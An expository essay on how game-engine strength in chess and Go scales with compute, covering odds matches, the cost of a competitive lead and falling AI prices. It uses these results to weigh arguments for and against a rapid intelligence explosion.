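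*Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (Uski, 2025) reports that Stockfish and Leela drew 99 of 100 blitz games played without prepared openings at TCEC in September 2025. Stockfish lost the other game by running out of time in a winning position. The same engines drew only 43 games in the Superfinal that ended that month, which used prepared openings. Faster games usually produce more mistakes, so the shorter thinking time can't explain the extra draws.

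Felten's forecast was therefore wrong about ratings on lists that use unbalanced openings, but close to right about results from the normal starting position. If Stockfish could also draw 99% of its games against a perfect player, it would be only 3 Elo weaker than that player. The blitz match can't show whether it could, because both programs may miss the same winning chances. The match does show that better play now has little effect on results between these two programs.

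A program can get near-perfect results without playing near-perfect moves. The starting position seems to leave a large margin for error, so the program can make many small mistakes and still draw. Unbalanced openings reduce that margin, so a program's Elo gap to perfect play also depends on which openings are used.

Openings that are too unbalanced also fail to show which program is stronger. If Black is lost from the start, two strong programs each win their game as White and the pair ends 1–1. Many of Stockfish's 23 losses in the 2026 Superfinal may have come from such openings, so the total is not a count of its blunders.

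### Positions with known answers

Endgame tablebases allow a direct test of how well programs play part of the game. These files give the correct result and best moves for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The first complete set was 140 terabytes, according to Regan, and contains a forced checkmate that takes 545 moves. Guy Haworth proposed using such tables to measure the skill of humans, and of programs that play without them. A correspondence-chess master commenting on Felten's post suggested having programs play from random seven-piece positions and relating their ratings to their share of wrong moves, but did not have the hardware to try it.

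*TCEC 19*, an account of a championship season, describes a game that shows how hard these endings can be. In a lower league, the program Combusken made a mistake that gave its opponent, Asymptote, a forced checkmate in 157 moves. Asymptote lost the forced win on its second move after that, and the game ended in a draw. Both programs were much weaker than Stockfish, so the game is little evidence of how well the best engines play such endings.

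The strongest engines can also look up endgame results in tablebases during play. In the 2024–25 Superfinal, 34% of games ended when a tablebase settled the result. The engines' remaining mistakes must mostly happen earlier, with more pieces on the board, where no complete table exists, so perfect endgame play doesn't show that a program is close to perfect in the rest of the game.

Solved games can be used to test the idea that top-level play constantly ends in draws. Researchers proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and in 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computer proof that standard Othello is a draw too. These proofs make it more plausible that chess is also a draw, but they don't measure how often the best programs make mistakes. Measuring that would require checking the programs' games against the solution, as researchers did in Connect Four.

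### Handicaps and the ceiling in Go

Regan expected the ceiling to be further away in Go than in chess, because each player makes over a hundred moves and a tiny difference can decide the game. Draws are also rare in Go, so they can't provide a similar bound. Go players often describe differences in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game.

Go professionals traditionally guessed that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. In 2018 Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, lost to Tencent's program FineArt despite a two-stone handicap. Programs have improved since then, so the traditional guess may be too low. But a handicap game between a human and a program measures only the gap between those two. There is no perfect player to test against, so any estimate of how many stones separate the best programs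 from perfect play is a guess.

The adversaries trained against KataGo provide firmer evidence that its limits come from the program rather than from Go itself, at least in the positions these attacks create. Even with a million visits per move, the 2022 version of KataGo scored only 18% against the ring attack, below the 25% that Regan's definition of top-class play requires. New adversaries also beat later versions.

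## What a fixed competitive edge costs in compute

Developers often need a program that beats its rivals, not one that plays perfectly. The slope of a log-linear curve gives the price of such an edge in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *d* Elo points, a lead of *E* points over a copy of the same program takes

10^(*E*/*d*)

times the copy's compute. The table applies this formula to four slopes. The last is close to what Alsakka's small chess network gained from longer searches.

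| Slope | 100-point lead (64% score) | 400-point lead (91%) | 800-point lead (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 Elo per doubling (KataGo, short searches) | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 500 per tenfold (Hex, training) | 1.6 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 242 per tenfold (chess, historical record) | 2.6 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 50 per doubling | 4 | 256 | 66,000 |

The compute needed for a 400-point lead varies so much because the slope is in the exponent. Small errors in the slope therefore also become large errors in the compute estimate. The historical chess slope has a standard error of 16 points, so the 95% range for a 400-point lead is roughly 30 to 80 times the opponent's compute.

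Even that range is probably too low for compute alone, because the historical slope also reflects decades of software improvements. Rebel 6, the 1990s program that hippke tested on modern hardware, gained only about 119 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 400-point lead would take about 2,300 times the compute.

### Extending a lead and keeping it

On the historical chess line, each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the compute a developer needs by 45. If the opponent has 1 unit, the developer needs 45 units to lead by 400 points and about 2,000 to lead by 800. The first 400 points take 44 extra units and raise the expected score from 50% to 91%. The next 400 take nearly 2,000 more units and raise it only to 99%.

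The lead depends only on the ratio of the two budgets:

lead = *d* × log₁₀(own compute/opponent's compute).

If both developers multiply their compute by ten, the lead stays the same, but the leading developer now needs 440 more units of compute than the opponent instead of 44.

A given ratio of compute gives the same lead at every budget only while the curve is straight. On a flattening curve, the lead shrinks as both budgets grow. When Laskos tested Houdini 3, the first three doublings of search added 820 Elo and the last three added 225. Eight times as much search therefore added about a quarter as much Elo in long searches as in short ones.

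### Exponential compute for linear improvement

Thompson and colleagues see the same pattern outside games. Economists usually model output as a power of each input, so that ten times the input always multiplies output by the same factor. Thompson and colleagues found instead that ten times the compute added a fixed amount of improvement in all five of the fields they studied. Three of these fields have direct economic value:

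| Field | Measure | Improvement per tenfold compute | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Average error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33°F | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structures, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 |
| Oil exploration | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that find oil or gas | 43 percentage points | 33 |

The weather data are the most convincing. The error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the compute of the US weather agency NOAA grew by about 50% a year. Forecasting models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Forecasters also repeat each forecast with slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. A model with blocks 1 km wide, a common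 goal, would need about 2,000 times as much compute and would reduce the error by about 1.1°F if the historical trend continued.

The other two results are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract compute figures for only five systems. In oil exploration, they first removed a trend of 14 percentage points a year to account for the easiest drilling sites running out. BP's compute grew by 70% a year, which corresponds to about 10 points a year at 43 points per tenfold increase. The result depends on separating these two large effects, which grew together. They had also hoped to study other companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and they did not trust Chevron's data.

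The data don't clearly rule out the economists' power law either. In three-day weather forecasts, a straight line against the logarithm of compute accounts for 94% of the variation in the error, while a power law accounts for 92% of the variation in the error's logarithm. These percentages are only roughly comparable, and neither equation is clearly better. But halving the 2017 error would take about 35,000 times the compute under the straight line and about 300 million times under the power law. The straight line must also fail eventually, since it would reach zero error after about nine tenfold increases in compute.

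### Taking the logarithm twice

In both chess and Go, playing strength grows as roughly the 0.6 power of compute. The growth looks different from a power law only when strength is measured in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law directly, using the logarithm of the Elo rating itself, and got an exponent of 0.05. They compare such low exponents with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output, and conclude that an extra unit of computing adds far less than an extra unit of other capital.

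The exponent of 0.05 has little meaning because it depends on where zero is set on the rating scale. It describes a rise from 2,000 to 2,242 Elo after a tenfold increase in compute. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating wouldn't change any predicted result, but the same rise would then be from 1,000 to 1,242, which gives an exponent of 0.09. The exponent for playing strength doesn't depend on the zero point. It is also higher than the exponents for physical capital, but that doesn't make computing the better investment, since playing strength isn't money.

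Weather forecast accuracy is measured in degrees, an ordinary physical unit rather than a logarithmic one, so "exponential compute for linear improvement" is a fair description of that record. Even so, the last degree of accuracy may be more or less useful to a farmer than the first.

### When a bigger budget stops mattering

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether a developer with a small budget eventually catches up with one that keeps spending more. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but only the big spender increases its budget. Based on estimates of recent AI progress, the small spender's effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year and the big spender's about 11.4-fold, so the ratio between them triples every year.

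Suppose these rates applied to two chess programs that follow the historical trend of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Both start with the same rating as a third program that never changes.

| Year | Small spender's score against the fixed program | Big spender's score against the fixed program | Big spender's lead over the small one | Score when the two play each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
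| 1 | 69% | 81% | 115 Elo | 66% |
| 2 | 83% | 95% | 231 | 79% |
| 4 | 96% | 99.7% | 462 | 93% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 99.999% | 924 | 99.5% |

The big spender's advantage in results against the fixed program peaks at around 13 percentage points during the second year and then almost disappears, but its advantage in Elo or playing strength keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap closes on it and "mighty" if the gap persists.

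The gap between two developers provably closes on any measure with an upper limit, because both approach the same limit. If the measure has no upper limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only if performance eventually grows more slowly than log(log(compute)).

A program is at this threshold if, for example, it gains 100 points from its first tenfold increase in compute, 50 from its second, 33 from its third, and 100/*n* from its *n*th. Its rating never stops rising. The big spender completes about 1.8 tenfold increases for each one the small spender completes, so its lead settles at about 60 points. The lead vanishes if the gains shrink faster than this, and it grows or at least never disappears if they shrink more slowly. On a log-linear Elo curve, the gains don't shrink at all, so the lead grows. Under Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini 3, the lead vanishes because the gains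 shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the logarithm of compute.

These theorems describe what happens as compute grows without limit, so no finite set of results can show which case applies. Gaps can grow for years before they close. In Connect Four, the Elo curve looked straight until the programs came close to perfect play, and after that more compute could barely improve them.

Even a tiny gap can matter when only the best performer wins. If a government gives a contract to whichever program scores highest on a test, the developer that spends the most on compute could keep winning even after the scores have nearly converged.

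### The same question for language models

Charts of language models often have a logarithmic compute axis too. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, the company showed that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose almost linearly with the logarithm of both training and search compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has stressed that such lines show steep diminishing returns, even though they look like steady progress, because each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required.

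Fogelson and colleagues explain why high accuracy takes so much compute with a simple model in which an answer is correct only if every word or word fragment in it is correct. Under a standard law for how training compute reduces errors, halving the share of wrong answers takes about 90 times the compute. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy, a tenfold reduction in errors, would take about 3 million times the compute. The model treats errors as independent and leaves out better algorithms, so it doesn't describe how much compute AI companies have actually used to achieve such gains.

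A single test is a poor guide to long-run growth because scores can't rise above 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into one capability index covering 179 models. A model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, much as the expected result of a game depends on the difference between two players' Elo ratings. They found that the index grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

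Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, a tenfold increase in training compute added an average of about 0.39 index points. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. At that average rate, closing the gap with compute alone would take about 520 times as much compute. Using each family's own rate instead gives estimates from about 190 to 6,300 times, so the figure is very uncertain.

As with Elo, the straight line becomes a power law on another scale. Ho and colleagues related their index to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Combined with the average slope, that relation implies that ten times the training compute multiplies the task length by about 4.2, an exponent of 0.62. This is almost the same as the exponent for playing strength in chess, but the units are so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

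Progress has been much faster than growth in training compute alone would produce. The best scores on a later version of the index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

### Falling prices

A given level of skill has also become much cheaper. The most expensive chess computers in Thompson and colleagues' record were those used for Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997, after which costs fell while programs kept improving. They report that computing costs fell 48% a year for chess systems and 117% a year for Go systems. No price can fall by more than 100%, so these figures probably describe growth in computing per dollar. If so, the same money bought 45 times as much compute after about ten years in chess and five in Go.

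Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability by a factor of about six each year, though their range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. At the central estimate, a developer limited to GPT-4's training compute would reach GPT-5's level after about three and a half years.

The price of using a model may be falling faster still. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The games include chess, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an example from the research in which the cost of scoring 75% on a set of advanced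 science questions fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much smaller decline. Adjusted for capability, list prices per token (a word or word fragment) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu measured prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach a given score. The price per token also misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's data don't establish that the price per completed task fell, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest options, so they don't contradict the estimates of a faster decline.

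Cheaper computing reduces what a fixed level of skill costs, but it doesn't change how many times more compute a developer needs to keep a lead over a rival who gets the same discount. A developer who needs 45 times the rival's compute still needs 45 times as much after the price falls to a tenth for both. An improvement that only one side has can reduce that ratio. In one-minute games, Stockfish 14 needed 16 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well, so a developer with sole access to the newer program would have had an advantage equivalent to 16 times the compute.

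Software that both sides share can still change how much compute a lead requires if it makes extra compute more useful. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much of the recent progress in language-model algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. If similar progress raised the chess slope from 242 to 300 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a 400-point lead would take about 22 times the opponent's compute instead of 45.

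## Arguments from game curves to the value of intelligence elsewhere

The curves for chess and Go also appear in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, starting an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer that extra intelligence may bring diminishing gains, as extra compute does in chess. Whether the game curves support that answer depends on the scale used for skill and on how closely research resembles playing a game.

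### From chess ratings to machine design

Felten made the sceptical case in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP:

1. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years.
2. Chess ratings rose only in a straight line over the same period.
3. Designing machines may be like chess. A machine's output as a designer would then rise with the logarithm of its intelligence.
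4. If so, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time *T* it reaches roughly *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.

Under step 4, a machine with an intelligence of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of a thousand. Felten found diminishing returns in machine design very plausible but admitted that nobody knows. He put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

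In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad extends the argument beyond chess. He relies mainly on the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, and concludes that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains on almost any measure. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing to grow faster than exponentially. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance, doubling the performance gain every year could require compute to grow 10-fold in the first year, 100-fold in the second, 10,000-fold in the third and 100-million-fold in the fourth.

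Thorstad also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He challenges believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and to explain why growth on that measure would bring proportional growth in the ability to design machines.

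Playing strength answers the first half of this challenge because it grows exponentially when compute does, though a sceptic could dismiss it as a rescaled Elo rating, as Felten did with ExpElo. The length of the tasks that language models can complete is a better answer because it is measured in ordinary working time. Ho and colleagues found that it grows as a power of training compute. Neither measure shows how fast a machine could improve its successors, so the second half of the challenge remains unanswered.

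### Putting playing strength into the growth equation

Elo and playing strength predict the same game results, but they lead to very different forecasts in step 4. Felten's equation treats a measure of skill as a speed of improvement, and the chess data don't show which measure it should use.

An invented model shows how much the choice matters. Define a machine's level as the amount of compute that would produce equal skill, and suppose that it improves at a speed proportional to its playing strength:

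speed of improvement = level^α.

Every machine in the table starts at level 1 with the same speed. One period is the time a machine would need to double its level at that starting speed. For the logarithmic rule, the speed is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the level.

| Rule for the speed | Where the exponent comes from | Periods to reach level 1,000 | Further periods to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
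| Logarithmic | Felten's argument | 149 | about 73,000 |
| α = 0.55 | Connect Four and Pentago, training | 48 | about 1,060 |
| α = 0.6 | Chess and Go, historical record | 37 | about 590 |
| α = 1 | Toy model with random numbers | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| α = 1.25 | Hex, training | 3.3 | 0.6 |

If the exponent is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, so each thousandfold increase takes longer than the last. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. If the exponent is above 1, the level becomes infinite in a finite time, which is four periods for the Hex exponent. No real machine could reach an infinite level, but growth could be very fast until it reached a physical limit.

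Some of the measured exponents are above 1 and others are below it, so game curves can't show which kind of growth to expect. The curves describe how compute affects the chance of winning, but the model depends on how a machine's level affects its research.

Later improvements may also be harder to find. Thorstad discusses an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the speed of improvement equals quality-weighted effort divided by the difficulty of the next step. If difficulty in the invented model rises as the 0.3 power of the level, the Hex exponent falls from 1.25 to 0.95 and the blow-up disappears.

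### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the sceptics' position an "intelligence fizzle". In this version, a machine that invests work *w* in improving itself gets a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that return raises the next one to log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any higher, so progress stops almost at once. This forecast is gloomier than Felten's, in which the machine keeps adding new gains to old ones.

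Yudkowsky accepts that giving a fixed chess program exponentially more compute brings roughly linear gains in Elo, but he notes that chess software had recently improved much faster than hardware. He puts Deep Blue at around 2,700 Elo on 11.8 billion arithmetic operations per second and the later program Deep Rybka 3 at 3,202 on 2.4 billion, which makes the newer program about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power. The comparison is rough, because the two ratings come from different pools and the operation count may leave out the special chess chips that did much of Deep Blue's work. The tests that ran old and new programs on the same hardware are better evidence, and they also show large gains from software.

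Chess is one of several cases in Yudkowsky's paper. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans seem to get far more than four times the practical benefit. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each successive step towards modern humans. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all these cases, and that choosing chess as the model for self-improving AI is arbitrary. He wants theories that explain why each curve has its shape.

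The evidence from evolution has weaknesses too. It comes from a single lineage, and fast progress over one stretch of a curve doesn't show that progress will continue over many more, which is Thorstad's objection to a similar argument by the philosopher David Chalmers.

Yudkowsky's example of a causal explanation is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He supposes that chips double in speed every 18 months with human designers, and that programs running on the chips then replace the designers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the 36-month figure, but he expects faster researchers to make faster progress. He adds that if the difficulty of improving chips rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent this acceleration, human engineers could not have kept chips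 improving exponentially, as they did.

Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in chip-making fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling of the transistor count took about 18 times as much research at the end as at the start. If the count doubled every two years, it grew about 3-million-fold over that period. By this rough estimate, the research needed per doubling grew only as about the 0.19 power of the transistor count. If machines did the research and their output grew as any power above 0.19 of their chips' transistor count, each doubling would take less time than the last.

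The exponents for Connect Four, chess and Hex are all well above 0.19. An exponent of 0.55 gave slow growth in the invented model but gives a blow-up here. This is because a given amount of research adds a fixed amount to the machine's level in the invented model, whereas in chip-making it added a slowly shrinking percentage. Whether AI research is more like the first case or the second matters more than whether the exponent is 0.55 or 1.25. Felten's assumption still matters, because the doublings would eventually slow down if researchers' output rose only with the logarithm of the chips' level.

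The calculation also covers only research. Thorstad stresses that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. New chips need factories, materials and energy, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky has a partial answer, since he expects a self-improving AI to rely mainly on better algorithms and existing computers.

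### Many ordinary minds against one strong one

In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a "World Team" that chose its moves by majority vote. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Several strong young players advised the team. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

Yudkowsky estimates that the team had about 10,000 times as many brain connections as Kasparov. He thinks it lost because people combine their abilities inefficiently. They have to explain ideas in words, and they can't copy a skill from one brain to another. Machines could avoid both limits, so the slow progress from adding more human scientists may be a poor guide to what copies of a machine could achieve.

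The game is weak evidence for this because it was a single result, the team played far better than its individual members could, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in a later footnote that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. It does show that the total brainpower on each side is a poor predictor of the winner.

### When a small advantage is enough

Even a small advantage from extra intelligence may have large consequences. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks a related sceptical argument into steps. According to this argument, many important problems become much harder as they grow, so the most intelligent agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can. It would therefore earn only slightly greater rewards, which would have only small long-term effects.

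The essay disputes every step. Agents can often use approximate solutions instead of exact ones, obtain more computing power, or change the problem. For instance, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Small rewards can also compound.

An investor who stakes a tenth of their capital on each of 1,000 even-money bets and wins 55% of them, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo, ends with about 150 times their starting capital. An investor who wins exactly half the bets loses more than 99% of theirs. A slight advantage can also be decisive when only the leader gets a prize, such as a contract for the highest-scoring program.

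These examples assume that the advantage lasts, but rivals may copy the better strategy or stop accepting the bets. Some important decisions, such as whether to start a war, also come up too rarely for a small advantage to show reliably.

Copying can spread an advantage even when skill has stopped growing. In a comment on Felten's follow-up post for Princeton CITP, Michael Morehouse pointed out that people could make almost unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess machines. Felten agreed but said nobody was doing so, because it would make very little difference to human life. Morehouse answered that an excellent stock-picking machine would be worth copying, and that the copies would eventually replace all the human stock-pickers. Felten's reply seems right for chess, where another excellent player is of little use, but it doesn't cover work that people would pay for.

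### How games differ from other work

Chess and Go have fixed rules, a clear winner and equal starting resources. A program can also simulate any line of play exactly, using only computation. These conditions make thinking unusually productive. A chemist, by contrast, can't be sure what a reaction will do without running it, which may take days.

Some fields depend on experiments more than others. Yudkowsky observes that particle accelerators and space telescopes are in constant demand, so physicists and astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly spend more time waiting. Many other laboratories close overnight so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people limit progress there more than equipment does. Pure mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, so it may be more like chess.

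Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that chaos in large social systems also limits long-term planning. Small differences can grow until the outcome is unpredictable, so beyond some point in the future, even a much more capable forecaster would do no better than one using simple rules. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a larger advantage in engineering than in leading companies or countries.

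They support this with cognitive test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored an average of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, but the executives earned about three times as much. This shows that intelligence is not the only thing that makes someone a leader. It is weak evidence about what abilities far beyond the human range could achieve, because everyone in the data was within that range.

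Other differences mean that game results could understate the value of intelligence elsewhere. A company can develop a new product or buy its rival, while a chess player can't invent a new piece, recruit help or persuade the opponent to resign a won game. Chess also limits how much a stronger player can gain. No comparable limit is known for science or engineering, though particular tasks within them have limits.

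A more capable player may lose to a less capable one that has more money, but the more capable player may also use its ability to acquire money. In chess, researchers can at least measure how much skill makes up for a poor start.

### Giving away a knight, a rook or a queen

In an odds match, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Ordinary engines play these games less well than their ratings suggest. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur rated about 1,100 describes playing Stockfish when it started without a rook. The amateur took about 20 games to draw and another 30 to win. A commenter on the essay explains that an engine that chooses moves by calculating perfect replies avoids risky attacks, because a perfect opponent would refute them.

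Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero for playing against opponents who make mistakes. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the volunteers generate training games in which a network that is a piece down plays against one that imitates humans. During play, the search models the opponent as continuing to make human errors, so it favors positions where people are likely to make them.

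These programs have beaten some of the world's best players in fast games. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) describes a match in which grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost 13 of 16 games despite starting with an extra knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura later did better with an extra rook but still lost. The table also includes results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

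| Human players | What Leela gave up | Human's time for the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
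| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games, and nobody else who tried finished ahead at that time limit. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped the humans considerably.

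Much longer time limits change the results more. Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in the fast games with rook odds against top grandmasters, but only 2,321 in Jerusalem, where it still moved quickly while its opponents had much longer to think. The organisers put the difference at about 600 Elo. In a 60-move game, each human gets about five minutes at the faster time limit and two hours at the slower one, which is about 4.6 doublings. Each doubling of thinking time was therefore worth roughly 130 Elo to the humans. The true figure may be lower, because many Jerusalem players were teenagers or young adults whose official ratings had probably not caught up with their ability.

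Leela's organisers estimate that, with that much time, a player rated about 2,400 would score 50% against Leela with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2,600 would score 50% with an extra knight. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won a slow match with an extra knight. Leela scored evenly when it started without one of its knights but struggled when it started without the other.

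Skill makes up for missing pieces only if the opponent makes mistakes. Against perfect play, a player missing a rook would almost certainly lose every game. In Jerusalem, every human who beat Leela after starting a rook ahead had an accuracy score of at least 97% on the website's measure, so they had to play very well to keep their advantage.

The number of remaining pieces matters too. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The beginner traded pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that each one was easy to check. The data's author also suspects that the data make Leela look somewhat stronger than it is.

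These matches show that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a large disadvantage in resources, at least for a while and against people who make mistakes. But the humans played without chess engines. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest outside chess is between an independent AI and people with their own AI tools. A club player with an extra rook and an ordinary chess engine would almost certainly beat Leela. The comparison is less clear when people's tools are much weaker than the AI they face, or when the AI can acquire more resources during the contest.

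### Evidence that could change minds

The best answer to Thorstad's challenge would come from AI research. Researchers could give automated AI developers increasing amounts of compute, then measure how much less compute the resulting systems need to reach a fixed level of skill. This measure doesn't depend on a rating scale. If each new system reduced the compute needed by a larger percentage than the last, for the same research budget, that would be evidence of acceleration. Shrinking reductions would support the sceptics, unless larger research budgets made up for them.

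Yudkowsky wants each side to write its theory as a set of growth curves, state which past observations would rule them out, and say how regular it expects the curves to be. Those who expect self-improvement to fizzle should be able to explain why chips improved exponentially for decades and why human intelligence evolved without each step taking exponentially longer. Those who expect explosive growth should explain why earlier improvements in AI software did not set it off.

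Barak and Edelman's claim could be tested in a different way. They imagine two firms, one run by an AI and the other by a human with AI engineers and advisers. If AI-run firms consistently did better over many years, their case for diminishing returns in long-term strategy would be much weaker. A single pair of firms could prove little, since luck or starting capital might decide the result.

The hardest argument to test is that a superior intelligence might find options nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, because such an intelligence would look for useful surprises and ignore useless ones. But he admits he doesn't know what observation could count against it, and says his case for an intelligence explosion is meant to work without this argument.
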